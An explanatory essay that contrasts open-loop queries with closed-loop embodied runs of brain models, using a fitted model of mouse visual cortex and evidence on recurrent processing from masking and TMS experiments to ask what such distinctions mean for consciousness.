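# Open-loop queries and closed-loop embodied running of brain models

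## What separates querying a brain model from running it

A brain model is a computer program that reproduces some of the activity of all or part of a nervous system. Neuroscientists use these programs in two ways. They can give a model a set of images chosen beforehand and record how its simulated neurons respond. Or they can connect its outputs to a simulated body and leave it running, so that the body's movements change the model's later sensory input. The running model looks more like an animal, but it is much less obvious whether it is any closer to having experiences. A law or research guideline that treated the two uses differently would have to define the difference exactly.

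Neuroscientists use both querying and running to check a model's accuracy. According to *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to rebuild brains in software, an investigator can compare the model's predictions with neural recordings that were not used to fit it, or place the model in a simulated or robotic environment and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Neither the survey nor control engineering, the field that supplies most of the vocabulary, addresses consciousness.

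### The two uses in equations

At any moment t a model has a state, x(t). The state contains everything about the model's past that bears on its future; for a network of simulated neurons it might be the voltage of every cell. The model also has an input u(t), such as an image, and an output y(t), such as a set of firing rates. Two equations connect them:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

The function f computes the next state from the current state and input, and g computes the output from the state. One step of t can last one video frame or a tenth of a millisecond.

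In an open-loop query the experimenter writes down the whole series u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on before the model starts. The output goes into a file and has no effect on what comes next. A closed-loop run needs two more equations, because the inputs now come from an environment that has a state of its own, e(t):

e(t+1) = h(e(t), y(t))

u(t) = s(e(t))

Here h describes how the environment, including any simulated body, changes given the model's output, and s describes what the senses detect of the environment. An output at time t alters the environment at t+1, and therefore the input at t+1. That input alters the model's state at t+2 and therefore its next outputs.

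A household thermostat can go through both procedures. A technician can take it off the wall, expose its sensor to 15, 18, 21 and 24 degrees in turn, and note at which temperatures it calls for heat. This is an open-loop query because the list of temperatures stays the same whatever the thermostat does. Back on the wall, the thermostat is the same inside, but it now runs in a closed loop because turning on the boiler warms the room and changes its next reading.

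Engineers usually use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to describe a controller rather than a test. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* describes open-loop systems as ones that apply a predetermined input without observing the result. The standard example is a boiler on a timer, where the controller's commands do not depend on the room's temperature. An open-loop query breaks the feedback loop at a different point, because the model's inputs do not depend on its commands.

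The equations imply that a model can repeat a closed-loop run exactly with no environment attached. Suppose someone records every input during the run, returns the model to its starting state, and feeds the recording in, along with the same random numbers if the model uses any. The starting states and first inputs match, so f produces the same next state, and the argument repeats at every step. This procedure is a form of replay, which in general means feeding recorded inputs, commands or neural activity into a system in place of live ones. The replay differs from the original in a counterfactual, a fact about what would have happened had something been different. If one simulated neuron had stayed silent in the original run, the body might have turned left instead of right, and the later inputs would have changed. If that neuron had stayed silent during the replay, the later inputs would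 have been the same because they were already recorded.

### Features that usually come together

When people contrast a model that "just processes images" with one that is "embodied", they tend to draw several distinctions at once, involving at least six features.

| Feature | What it is | Place in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal recurrence | Feedback connections inside the model | Inside f: one part of the state affects another, which affects it in return |
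| Persistent state | Activity or memory carried from one moment or input to the next without a reset | x(t+1) depends on x(t) |
| Feedback through the world | Outputs that change later inputs | h and s, outside the model |
| Virtual body | A simulated body with senses and effectors, in a simulated environment | Part of e, h and s |
| Plasticity | Lasting change in connection strengths caused by activity | A change in f itself |
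| Length of run | Time from the start to the stop or reset | The number of steps |

The only difference by definition between an open-loop query and a closed-loop run is that the closed-loop run includes feedback through the world. Either can have or lack any of the other features, although some combinations are rare in practice.

Recurrence is the feature that people most often mistake for a closed loop. A network can have feedback connections between all its layers and still take its inputs from a fixed list. Signals then circulate inside it for as long as the experimenter allows, while nothing outside responds. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in a simulated fly nervous system with no body attached. Weak input to the smell receptors set off activity in about two thirds of the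 cells that encode odours, and the activity continued after the input stopped. The paper attributes this to a loop of connections that excite one another more strongly in the model than in the animal. The activity is probably biologically wrong, but it shows that a model can keep itself active with no world to act on.

Recurrence and persistent state can also occur separately. An experimenter can let a recurrent network settle on one image and then reset its activity before showing the next, so that nothing carries over between images. A simulated neuron can also hold a trace of the past without any feedback connection. The neurons in the fly model, for example, leak their charge with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so about 37% of a disturbance remains 20 milliseconds after the input that caused it has died away.

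A closed-loop controller can be memoryless, meaning that x(t+1) depends on u(t) alone and each new input overwrites whatever was there before. The simplest thermostat works this way, though many real ones switch on and off at slightly different temperatures, which gives them one bit of memory. A memoryless controller can do more than simple reflexes. In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) gave a simulated agent with a reactive controller two tasks that seem from the outside to require internal state. One was a visually guided orientation task in which the sensory input could be inverted, and the other was telling objects apart. The agent managed both, which they explain by its recent history of interaction with its surroundings. This could work because an agent's position and heading depend on what it did earlier, so e can carry information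 about the past even if x does not. A virtual animal that behaves as though it remembers may therefore be driven by a brain model with no persistent state.

A model with a body can have more than one loop to close. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of simulated animals, distinguishes the loop between the nervous system and the body from the loop between the body and its surroundings. A simulated insect that senses the position of its own legs closes the first loop even on a bare floor with nothing to see or smell. A body can also be present while no loop runs through the brain model. The review describes work in which researchers replayed a primate's recorded reaching movements through a simulated arm to infer what the muscles' stretch sensors would have signalled. The arm moved and had simulated sensors, but nothing in the simulation controlled it. A program without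 a body can also run in a minimal closed loop if its output selects the next picture it will process.

Plasticity is likewise independent of whether a model is queried or run. Minnick and colleagues froze every connection strength while their virtual fly found its way around obstacles. In separate tests without a simulated body, they weakened connections according to the cells' responses to a preset odour. The distinction between plasticity and persistent state is partly a matter of convention, since a modeller could count the connection strengths as a slowly changing part of the state x. In practice, the two differ in what a reset erases. Clearing a network's activity erases a fraction of a second of its history, whereas restoring its original connection strengths erases whatever it has learned.

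Length of run has the least logical connection to the loop of any feature, though it probably strongly influences people's intuitions, since "running" suggests something that goes on for a long time. The fly model's tests without a body lasted three seconds and its navigation runs lasted at most twenty, both far short of a day. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how far their learning extends, from seconds through days to years, but an open-loop query can also be long. An experimenter could give a model a week of film, for example.

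### Fitted cortex models and connectome models

Where f comes from is a separate matter from how anyone uses it. Two kinds of brain model differ sharply on this point.

A fitted cortex model is an artificial network trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. Researchers record from an animal's cortex while the animal watches images or video, show the same material to the network, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the recordings. Then they test it on material left out of the training. Such a model of mouse visual cortex can accurately predict how particular neurons respond, but the training does not require its internal connections to resemble those of the mouse, except where the designers have built in a resemblance.

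A connectome model takes its connections from a map of an animal's neurons and synapses, usually traced in electron-microscope images of very thin slices of tissue. The map shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how each neuron behaves, so the modeller has to get that from somewhere else. Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron the same simple equation and set the strength of each connection by its synapse count. They used each cell's predicted chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits, and took the remaining values from an earlier published model without retuning them. Their model leaves out electrical synapses, spontaneous activity and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how a whole circuit responds.

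Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writing well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. By this standard, a fitted cortex model is normally a simulation. A connectome model is at least an attempt at emulation, though it may be a poor one because so much biology is missing.

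Much work falls in between. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly body whose controller has the fly connectome built into its architecture. Other groups take the wiring of the fly's visual system from a map and optimise the unknown parameters for a task. Minnick and colleagues accept that fitted models reach an accuracy they do not aim for with their own, but object that fitting the parameters makes it impossible to tell how much the wiring alone explains. They cite a case in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. A trained component between brain and body can evidently produce much of the behaviour, so lifelike movement is weak evidence about the brain model.

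The term "digital twin" can mislead readers who move between these literatures because its meaning varies. Many neuroscientists call a fitted cortex model a functional digital twin, even if it has no body. Wang-Chen and Ramdya reserve the term "neuromechanical digital twin" for a model of a particular animal's brain and body that is placed in a physics simulator and receives new measurements from the real animal while the model runs.

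### Consciousness and what might suffice for it

Consciousness here means the capacity to have any experience at all. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A being that experienced colours and shapes but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. The distinction matters because most worries about mistreating a brain model are about suffering, and evidence that a model had some visual experience would not by itself show that it could suffer.

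Three families of theory give different accounts of what consciousness requires.

According to recurrent-processing theory, a sensory signal becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones and the stages keep influencing each other. On this theory, a single forward sweep of activity from the eye is unconscious, however much information the brain extracts from it.

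According to workspace theories, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it is available to all of them at once, for use in memory, speech and decisions. In the version neuroscientists test most, this happens through ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of a signal across the brain.

Enactive theories locate experience in the activity of a whole organism dealing with its surroundings. Many versions hold that perceiving partly consists of a practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. *The brain as part of an enactive system* describes the brain as participating in the organism's activity rather than representing or computing information.

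All three began as accounts of living creatures. Applying the recurrent-processing or workspace account to a computer program also requires computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, whatever physical system does it. Someone who rejects functionalism, perhaps because they think experience depends on metabolism or on the physical properties of real neurons, can grant that a program has all the feedback or broadcasting these accounts require and still deny that it experiences anything, whether it is queried or run.

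Accepting functionalism still leaves open whether an open-loop query can carry out all of the right computation. If that computation is f alone, it can. If the computation also includes h and s, a query carries out only part of it, even when the model goes through exactly the same states as it would in a closed-loop run. Appealing to counterfactuals does not settle the question, because f determines what the model would have done with other inputs in both uses. An open-loop query lacks an environment in which other outputs would have led to other inputs, and functionalists can disagree about whether that environment is part of the computation.

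## A model of mouse visual cortex queried with images and video

Neuroscientists mostly use fitted cortex models for open-loop queries. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model of mouse visual cortex in enough detail to follow a query from a video frame to a predicted neural response. The model is recurrent and carries some activity from each frame to the next, but it has no body and outputs only predicted responses. It is therefore a good example of a brain model with internal feedback but no feedback through the world.

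### Recordings from mice watching films

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. Each mouse had its head fixed under a microscope and its left eye facing a monitor, but it could walk or run on a treadmill. The mice's excitatory neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. In *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, Bai (2025) reports that the mice watched clips of action films such as *Mad Max*, because movement strongly activates their visual system.

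A camera tracked the position and size of the pupil, and a sensor measured the treadmill's speed. Running did not affect the film, but eye movements changed what the mice saw by shifting the film's image on the retina. The mice were therefore in a small closed loop through their gaze, even though the researchers had chosen the film in advance.

The microscope measured each neuron only six or seven times a second. The researchers interpolated between these measurements to match the video's rate of about 30 frames a second. The model predicts a response for every frame, but the recordings are too slow to confirm its predictions about changes that take much less than 150 milliseconds.

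The team trained the part of the model shared by all the animals on more than 900 minutes of recordings pooled from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze this part and fitted only the rest of the model to each new mouse. The resulting models needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to match the accuracy on new film of models trained from scratch on more than an hour of data.

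The team also fitted a model to the mouse from the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). Researchers in that project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, then sliced the same cubic millimetre of tissue and mapped its wiring with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues did not use the wiring map for training, but the parameters the model learned for each neuron still reflected some of the anatomy. A simple classifier could use them to identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

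### From a video frame to a predicted response

When someone queries the model of the MICrONS mouse with a film clip, the model takes in one video frame at each step. It also takes in the pupil's position, the pupil's diameter and how fast it is changing, and the treadmill's speed. It processes these inputs in four modules.

The perspective module calculates the image that reaches the retina. A small network converts the pupil's position into three angles of eye rotation. The module then traces a ray from each point on a simulated retina to where it would hit the monitor, and calculates the brightness there from the four nearest pixels.

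The modulation module converts running speed and pupil size into eight numbers that represent how active and alert the animal is. It is a small recurrent network, so they depend on the animal's recent as well as current behaviour.

The core does most of the work. It begins with layers of filters that detect patterns in space and over short stretches of time, using the current frame and earlier ones. Their output goes, together with the numbers from the modulation module, into a larger recurrent network of a standard type called long short-term memory (LSTM). This network has a memory C and an output H, which it updates at every frame:

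C(t) = F(t) × C(t−1) + I(t) × G(t)

H(t) = O(t) × tanh(C(t))

C and H are large grids of numbers, and the multiplication is entry by entry. G is new content that the network could add to its memory. F, I and O are "gates" with values between 0 and 1. The network recalculates them at each frame from its current input and its previous output, H(t−1). F sets how much of the old memory is kept, I sets how much new content is added, and O sets how much of the memory passes to the rest of the model.

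The readout module turns H into predictions for individual neurons. For each neuron it goes to one location in the grid, takes the 512 numbers there, h(t), and calculates the predicted response:

r(t) = exp(h(t) · w + b)

Here w is a list of 512 weights and b is a constant, both fitted to that neuron. The exponential keeps the prediction above zero. The model then moves to the next frame. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *calcium_2p-wang_2025-3DCNN*, the documentation for a tool that runs the released model, describes the output as a table with one row per frame and one column per neuron, for up to 9,941 neurons per recording session.

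In the notation of the earlier equations, the state x(t) consists of the memories and outputs of the two recurrent networks, plus the last few frames that the filters still need. The input u(t) consists of the video frame and the three kinds of behavioural data. The output y(t) is the list of predicted responses, which does not feed back into u(t).

The model takes eye position, pupil size and running speed as inputs recorded from the mouse in the laboratory, and never generates them itself. When researchers feed in the recorded eye positions, they replay one side of the mouse's gaze loop: the simulated retina moves as the mouse's eye did, regardless of what happens in the simulated cortex. The Brain Encoding Response Generator tool omits even this replay and takes only video from the user. Wang and colleagues describe the model as covering parts of the mouse visual system "under passive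 viewing conditions" and name freely moving animals as a goal for later work.

### What the model remembers between frames and clips

The core has a persistent state because C(t) depends on C(t−1), and the gate F determines how long a trace lasts in it. If F stayed at 0.9, about 4% of a trace would remain after 30 frames, or one second. At 0.99, about 74% would. In the trained network, the gates change with the input, so there is no single decay rate.

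The filters at the start of the core also take in several frames at once, so they use a little of the past without recurrence. *Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025), an independent analysis of the released model, reports that these filters can capture patterns lasting up to 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 70-frame video samples, which last 2.33 seconds. Users can run longer clips, and MICrONS Explorer's *MICrONS Functional Data* describes predicted responses to 250 ten-second natural film clips.

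It is less clear whether the model carries anything over from one clip to the next. Wang and colleagues do not specify this in their paper or settle it in the notes published with their code. Most likely, each clip starts from the same blank state, so the model's history is no longer than the clip. The training samples are separate excerpts that the network processes five at a time, so a sample from the middle of a recording has no earlier state to start from unless the software saves one. The Brain Encoding Response Generator tool accepts a batch of videos and returns only predicted responses, and its documentation lists no option for supplying a state left over from an earlier video.

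If so, researchers can show the clips in any order, or all at once on different machines, and get the same results. Once someone has run the model, others can look up its responses instead of calculating them again. MICrONS Explorer distributes a file of the predicted responses to the 250 clips, covering 104,171 recorded units. A file like this could not replace a closed-loop run, because the later inputs aren't known until the model has produced the outputs that lead to them.

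Bertram and colleagues also examined what the recurrent part contributes. They gave the model moving gratings, dots and lines, and compared the activity at each stage with recordings from the retina and primary visual cortex of mice. The recurrent stage was the best at separating the stimuli, but its activity unfolded over time differently from activity in either the retina or the cortex. The readout stage achieved its accuracy by combining many specialised features, which does not resemble how the mouse's neurons are organised. Bertram and colleagues suggest that such models may work more like other large neural networks than like brains.

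They studied only one model with a limited set of stimuli, so the conclusion is tentative, but it fits the earlier description of fitted cortex models as simulations rather than emulations. A network can therefore be recurrent and predict cortical activity well without the kind of recurrence that recurrent-processing theory requires.

### How well the predictions match

A neuron responds differently each time the same film plays, so even a perfect model could not match any single recording exactly. Wang and colleagues allow for this by dividing the model's correlation with the recordings by an estimate of the best correlation possible:

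CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, after averaging each over repeated showings. CC_max is the estimated ceiling:

CC_max = √{ [N × Var(ȳ) − V] / [(N − 1) × Var(ȳ)] }

N is the number of showings, ȳ is the neuron's response averaged across showings, Var(ȳ) is the variance of that average over the film, and V is the variance over the film within each showing, averaged across showings. If the neuron responds identically every time, V equals Var(ȳ) and the ceiling is 1. If its responses are pure noise, averaging divides their variance by N, so the numerator and the ceiling are both about 0.

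For the MICrONS mouse, the median neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session. Models trained on each session alone scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Squaring the score gives a rough estimate of how much of the repeatable variation in a neuron's response the model captures. For the first range, that is about 34% to 58%.

The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as flashing dots, drifting patterns and visual noise. In a separate test on three mice, Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's preferred edge orientation in the animal and in the model. For the 11% of neurons that the model predicted to be most selective, the median difference was 4 degrees. This is impressive for a model trained only on film, although all the tests involved a head-fixed mouse in front of a monitor.

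Removing the perspective module reduced accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the modulation module reduced it by 2.8%. These reductions are a poor measure of how much a mouse's behaviour matters to its visual cortex, because the score averages over repeated showings, which cancels out much of the difference between a showing when the mouse ran and one when it sat still. Any brain activity that varies between showings of the same film also counts as noise, including activity the brain generates itself. A model could therefore get a perfect score while leaving out much of what happens in a living cortex.

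### Inception loops and mass screening

Bai compares experimenting on the model to practising in a flight simulator. The scientist is the pilot, choosing what to try next, and the simulated brain is the aircraft. The main advantage is the number of possible experiments. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told Bai that researchers could run many more on an accurate model and then test the most promising ones in a real brain.

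In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) fitted models to neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, then calculated each model neuron's response to 1.2 million natural images. The monkeys had seen only 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session, at a rate of 15 images every 2.1 seconds. At that rate, showing them 1.2 million images would have taken about 47 hours without a break. The search showed that many neurons have one kind of image feature that excites them and another that suppresses them. The networks had no recurrence, so no query affected the model's response to later ones.

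Researchers can also use a model to design images and then test them in the animal, a procedure called an inception loop. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes two days. On the first day, the researchers showed a mouse 5,100 natural images and recorded its neurons. Overnight, they trained a set of networks to predict the responses and used them to create an image that would excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. They also created 20 more images for the same neuron that looked as different from one another as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum response in the model. On the second day, they showed the images to the mouse and recorded the same neurons again.

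Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, fairly close to the 85% that the model predicted. When Ding and colleagues used the model to search more than 41 million natural image patches, only 0.006% reached the 85% level, so such images would have been very hard to find any other way. Many of the neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to any piece of a certain texture in another part.

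Ding and colleagues call this a closed-loop experiment, and in their sense it is, since the mouse's responses on the first day determine what it sees on the second. But the model itself is run open-loop, because it does not control a body or receive feedback about its effects on the mouse. The researchers close the loop by training the model, picking the neurons, deciding when an image is good enough and putting the mouse back under the microscope.

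The overnight step of creating an image is harder to classify. As Karantzas and colleagues describe the method, a program starts with an image of random noise and calculates how to change each pixel to increase a model neuron's response. It makes a small change, runs the model on the new image, and repeats this many times. The model's output therefore affects its next input, which meets the definition of a closed-loop run without a virtual body. But the networks in both studies keep no memory between rounds, so only the image carries information from one round to the next. The program also uses the model's internal connection strengths to decide how to change the image, which an ordinary environment could not do. A guideline that covered every brain model whose outputs change its inputs would also cover this routine calculation.

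### What closing the loop would take

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to control a virtual body with a fitted cortex model of this kind. Wang and colleagues have released the model of the MICrONS mouse for anyone to download, so access is unlikely to be the obstacle, and regulating the model's use would be harder. But the model lacks several things that a closed-loop run needs.

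The most obvious missing part is a motor readout, which would turn predicted neural activity into movement. The model covers only excitatory neurons in visual areas. In a mouse, signals from these areas pass through many other parts of the brain and the spinal cord before a muscle moves. An engineer could train a decoder to skip these steps and estimate running speed directly from visual activity. However, running speed is already one of the model's inputs, so the decoder might simply recover that input. If its estimate then became the next input, the virtual mouse might keep running only because it was already running. The engineer could check for this by holding the running input constant and seeing whether the decoded speed still changed with the film. Even a decoder that passed this check might generate most of the behavior itself, as in the case of the worm connectome and the fly's body.

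The virtual body would also have to supply the data that came from the real mouse. A physics simulator can easily provide running speed, but eye position needs a model of how the mouse moves its eyes, and pupil size needs a model of both arousal and light. The perspective module is built for an eye looking at a flat monitor in a fixed place, so the engineer would have to replace that part with software that draws a three-dimensional world from the position of the eye. A freely moving virtual mouse would also turn its head constantly, which the recorded mice could not do.

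The software would then have to process one frame at a time and keep the core's memory throughout the run. This is a small change to the code, but it would take the model far outside its training conditions. A ten-minute run has 18,000 frames, about 257 times as many as a training sample. The memory might remain stable for that long, or it might drift into states that never occurred in training, making the predictions meaningless.

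The combination of inputs would also be new. When a real mouse runs through a room, its surroundings move past at a speed that matches its steps. In the recordings, the video did not depend on the mouse's running, so the model had no systematic chance to learn how visual cortex responds when the two match. This could lead to serious errors, because some neurons in mice respond specifically to a mismatch between running and visual motion. The errors could also build up, because a wrong prediction could turn the body the wrong way, changing the view and causing more wrong predictions.

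Checking the accuracy of the predictions would also be difficult. Wang and colleagues could test theirs because a mouse had watched the same film, but every closed-loop run generates a new film. An experimenter could save the video from the virtual mouse's eye and show it to a real mouse under a microscope. But that mouse would be watching passively, and its responses might differ from those of a mouse controlling its own view.

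## Brief and masked images: what recurrent-processing theory requires

Most queries of a fitted cortex model last a few seconds, and some consist of a single still image. Recurrent-processing theory gives little support to the idea that this is too short for any experience. Victor Lamme, the neuroscientist who proposed the theory, relied heavily on experiments in which people see an image for a few hundredths of a second. In his account, an image becomes conscious when activity returns from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which takes about a tenth of a second in a living brain.

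### The feedforward sweep and the returning activity

Signals from the eye can reach the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, about 35 milliseconds after an image appears. V1 passes them on to higher visual areas, which respond to motion, shapes and whole objects. Lamme calls this first passage the feedforward sweep. It crosses most of the visual system within roughly 100 milliseconds and can extract enough information to categorise an object or start a movement. According to recurrent-processing theory, none of this processing is conscious yet.

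Higher areas also send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within an area influence their neighbours. The effects appear in the later part of a neuron's response. A V1 neuron responds to only a small patch of the view. If the patch contains a texture, the neuron's first burst of activity is about the same whether the texture belongs to an object or to the background, but a little later the neuron fires more strongly if it belongs to an object. The patch looks the same in both cases, so the difference must come from other neurons that take in more of the scene.

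Lamme thinks this exchange is enough for conscious vision, even if the person pays no attention to the image and could not report it. Workspace theorists disagree because they think the information must spread well beyond the visual areas.

### Masking

A target image that people would easily see on its own can become invisible if a second image, the mask, appears a few hundredths of a second later. According to Lamme, the sweep from the target has already left V1 when the mask's signals arrive there. Feedback about the target then reaches V1 while it is responding to the mask, so the exchange breaks down.

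Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme tested this in *Masking Disrupts Reentrant Processing in Human Visual Cortex* (2007). They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while people tried to detect a square that differed from its surroundings only in texture. With a mask, participants did no better than chance. *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia*, a later EEG study, summarises the timing. Before 110 milliseconds, seen and unseen squares both produced strong activity on both sides of the head, over higher visual areas. Between 110 and 140 milliseconds, only the unmasked squares produced activity further back, nearer to V1. Feedback should produce this order, with higher areas active first and lower ones active again afterwards. A similar experiment by Van Loon and colleagues found that masking left responses before 120 milliseconds unchanged but weakened those after 150 milliseconds.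 Participants with larger later responses were more accurate.

If masking spares the feedforward sweep, it should not affect movements that start early enough. Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch (2014), in *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*, measured how quickly and accurately people moved their eyes towards a target. Masking reduced accuracy overall but did not affect the fastest eye movements. Reducing the target's contrast, which weakens the signal from the start, impaired even the fastest ones.

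EEG cannot trace a signal from one area to another, so the late activity could have another explanation. In *Visual masking*, a review of the field, the vision scientist Bruno Breitmeyer describes his original view that a fast pathway carrying the mask suppressed a slower pathway carrying the target, without feedback. He still considers it roughly right, but accepts that newer recordings cast serious doubt on a purely feedforward version.

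### Interrupting the feedback directly

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) offers a more direct test. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the cortex beneath it. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of unconscious perception, reports that a single pulse to the visual cortex about 90 milliseconds after an image appears can impair perception of the image much as a mask does. The first signals reach V1 some 50 milliseconds before the pulse, so the pulse is probably disrupting later activity.

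A magnetic pulse over V5, a higher visual area that responds to motion, makes people see moving spots of light that aren't there. In *Fast Backprojections from the Motion to the Primary Visual Area*, Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) added a second pulse over V1 and varied the interval between the two. As *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* recounts, people saw less motion when the V1 pulse came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the V5 pulse, with the largest effect at 25 milliseconds. A V1 pulse that came first did not have this effect. The activity started in V5, so V1 could not have been needed to carry the signal there from the eye. The second pulse most likely disturbed feedback from V5 to V1.

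This is good evidence that feedback to V1 is necessary for at least one kind of visual experience, although flashes caused by magnetic pulses are not typical of vision. It is much weaker evidence that the feedback is sufficient, because the rest of each participant's brain was working normally and participants had to use it to describe what they saw.

### Newer experiments and a challenge

Researchers can interrupt the later activity more precisely in mice. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used light to silence V1 at chosen moments while mice distinguished figures from backgrounds. The mice needed the delayed part of the V1 response to do this well. Silencing higher visual areas reduced the extra V1 activity that figures produce, which suggests that some of it comes from feedback.

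In another mouse experiment, *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* (2022), researchers silenced V1 either as soon as an image changed or 200 milliseconds later. The late silencing left V1's first response intact and harmed performance only in sessions when the mice reacted slowly. V1's late activity may therefore matter only because a slow mouse hasn't decided yet. Both experiments measure what mice can do with visual information, so the evidence for a link to experience comes mostly from humans.

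Even in people, recurrence that helps with a task need not be what makes an image conscious. Seijdel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, showed 60 people objects against increasingly complex backgrounds. Recurrent processing was critical for recognising objects in complex scenes, but the feedforward sweep may suffice for an object on its own. People consciously see isolated objects too, so a defender of the theory has to say that recurrence also occurs there, even though recognition may not require it.

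Michel and Doerig raise a more serious problem in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness* (2022). In some displays, a line with a small kink to the left appears in a rapid stream of other lines. If a line with a kink to the right follows several hundred milliseconds later, the two kinks cancel out and people see a straight line. The brain must have stored the first kink until then without the person experiencing it separately. Lamme's supporters often explain negative reports by suggesting that people briefly saw something and then forgot it, but that doesn't work well here because people do report an experience, of the two kinks combined. Supporters could still argue that the brain stores the first kink without the right kind of recurrence. They would then need an independent way to distinguish that kind of recurrence from mere storage.

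### What happens when an image lasts one frame

In a living brain, recurrent activity often begins after a brief image has disappeared. A short image therefore doesn't by itself rule out experience during a query, provided the brain model keeps processing after the image ends.

The people in the masking experiments were also very nearly in an open-loop query. The experimenters fixed the image sequence in advance, and each target disappeared before an eye movement could change how it fell on the retina, but the participants still saw the unmasked squares.

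The fitted model of mouse cortex behaves differently because its core feeds its output back to itself only when it moves on to the next video frame. If a query consists of one frame and starts from a blank state, there is no earlier output to feed back, so the signal passes through the model once without using the recurrent connections. If the experimenter adds one second of blank frames, activity left by the image can circulate through the core another 30 times. For this model, the number of steps between resets matters more than how long the image is on screen. Resetting the core after every frame would make it a purely feedforward network.

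### Recurrence over time and feedback between areas

*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) counts long short-term memory networks, the type used in the mouse model's core, as recurrent. These networks are recurrent in the sense that their earlier output affects their later output, but Lamme's experiments concern a more specific arrangement, in which a higher area changes the activity of a lower area that has already responded.

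The mouse model has no such pair of areas. It predicts the responses of a simulated V1 neuron and a simulated neuron in a higher area by reading numbers from the same grid, and neither sends signals to the other. The core's frame-to-frame feedback lets information from the recent past and from neighbouring parts of the image affect the current response, but it does not reproduce the signals exchanged between V5 and V1.

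The training data would have made this feedback hard to learn anyway. Feedback from V5 can reach V1 within a single video frame, which lasts about 33 milliseconds. The microscope was also too slow to separate a neuron's first response from its delayed one, so a single reading blends the two. A model could match that reading by computing their combined effect in one forward pass.

To test how much the model's recurrence contributes, an experimenter could show the model textured figures like those the mice saw. If its V1 neurons responded more strongly to figures than to backgrounds, the experimenter could set the core's previous output and memory to zero at every frame and show the figures again. If the difference remained, the feedforward filters would be enough to produce it. If it disappeared, the model would be using its recurrence for something like what feedback does in mice, though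 perhaps by a different mechanism.

Researchers still debate how useful the brain's recurrence is for vision. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) argue that recurrence does much more than auxiliary jobs such as directing attention and adjusting the overall strength of responses, partly because it lets a network of limited size perform long computations by reusing its neurons. They contrast this with a convenient view on which feedforward processing does the core work and recurrence has the auxiliary jobs.

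### The two indicators and the biological reading

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived a list of "indicator properties" from several theories so that people could look for them in AI systems. Two of them come from recurrent-processing theory, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) lists both:

- RPT-1: the system's input modules use "algorithmic recurrence".
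- RPT-2: these modules produce representations of what is perceived that are organised and integrated.

An input module is a part of the system that processes sensory input. Recurrence is "algorithmic" when the calculation applies the same operation again to its own earlier results, whether or not the hardware is recurrent. RPT-2 reflects Lamme's view that the feedforward sweep can detect features and categories, but recurrence organises them into a scene with objects in particular places.

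The mouse model satisfies RPT-1 if it runs for more than one frame. RPT-2 is harder to judge because the model was trained to predict each neuron's activity separately, which it can do without representing a scene as a whole. The figure test would provide some evidence either way, but a model could pass it without representing where objects are relative to one another. Neither indicator mentions a body or actions.

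*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), the updated version of the method, uses the indicators to inform how confident people should be that a particular system is conscious. A model with both indicators would be a somewhat better candidate than a model with one, but someone who had little confidence in the theory would still think either was unlikely to be conscious.

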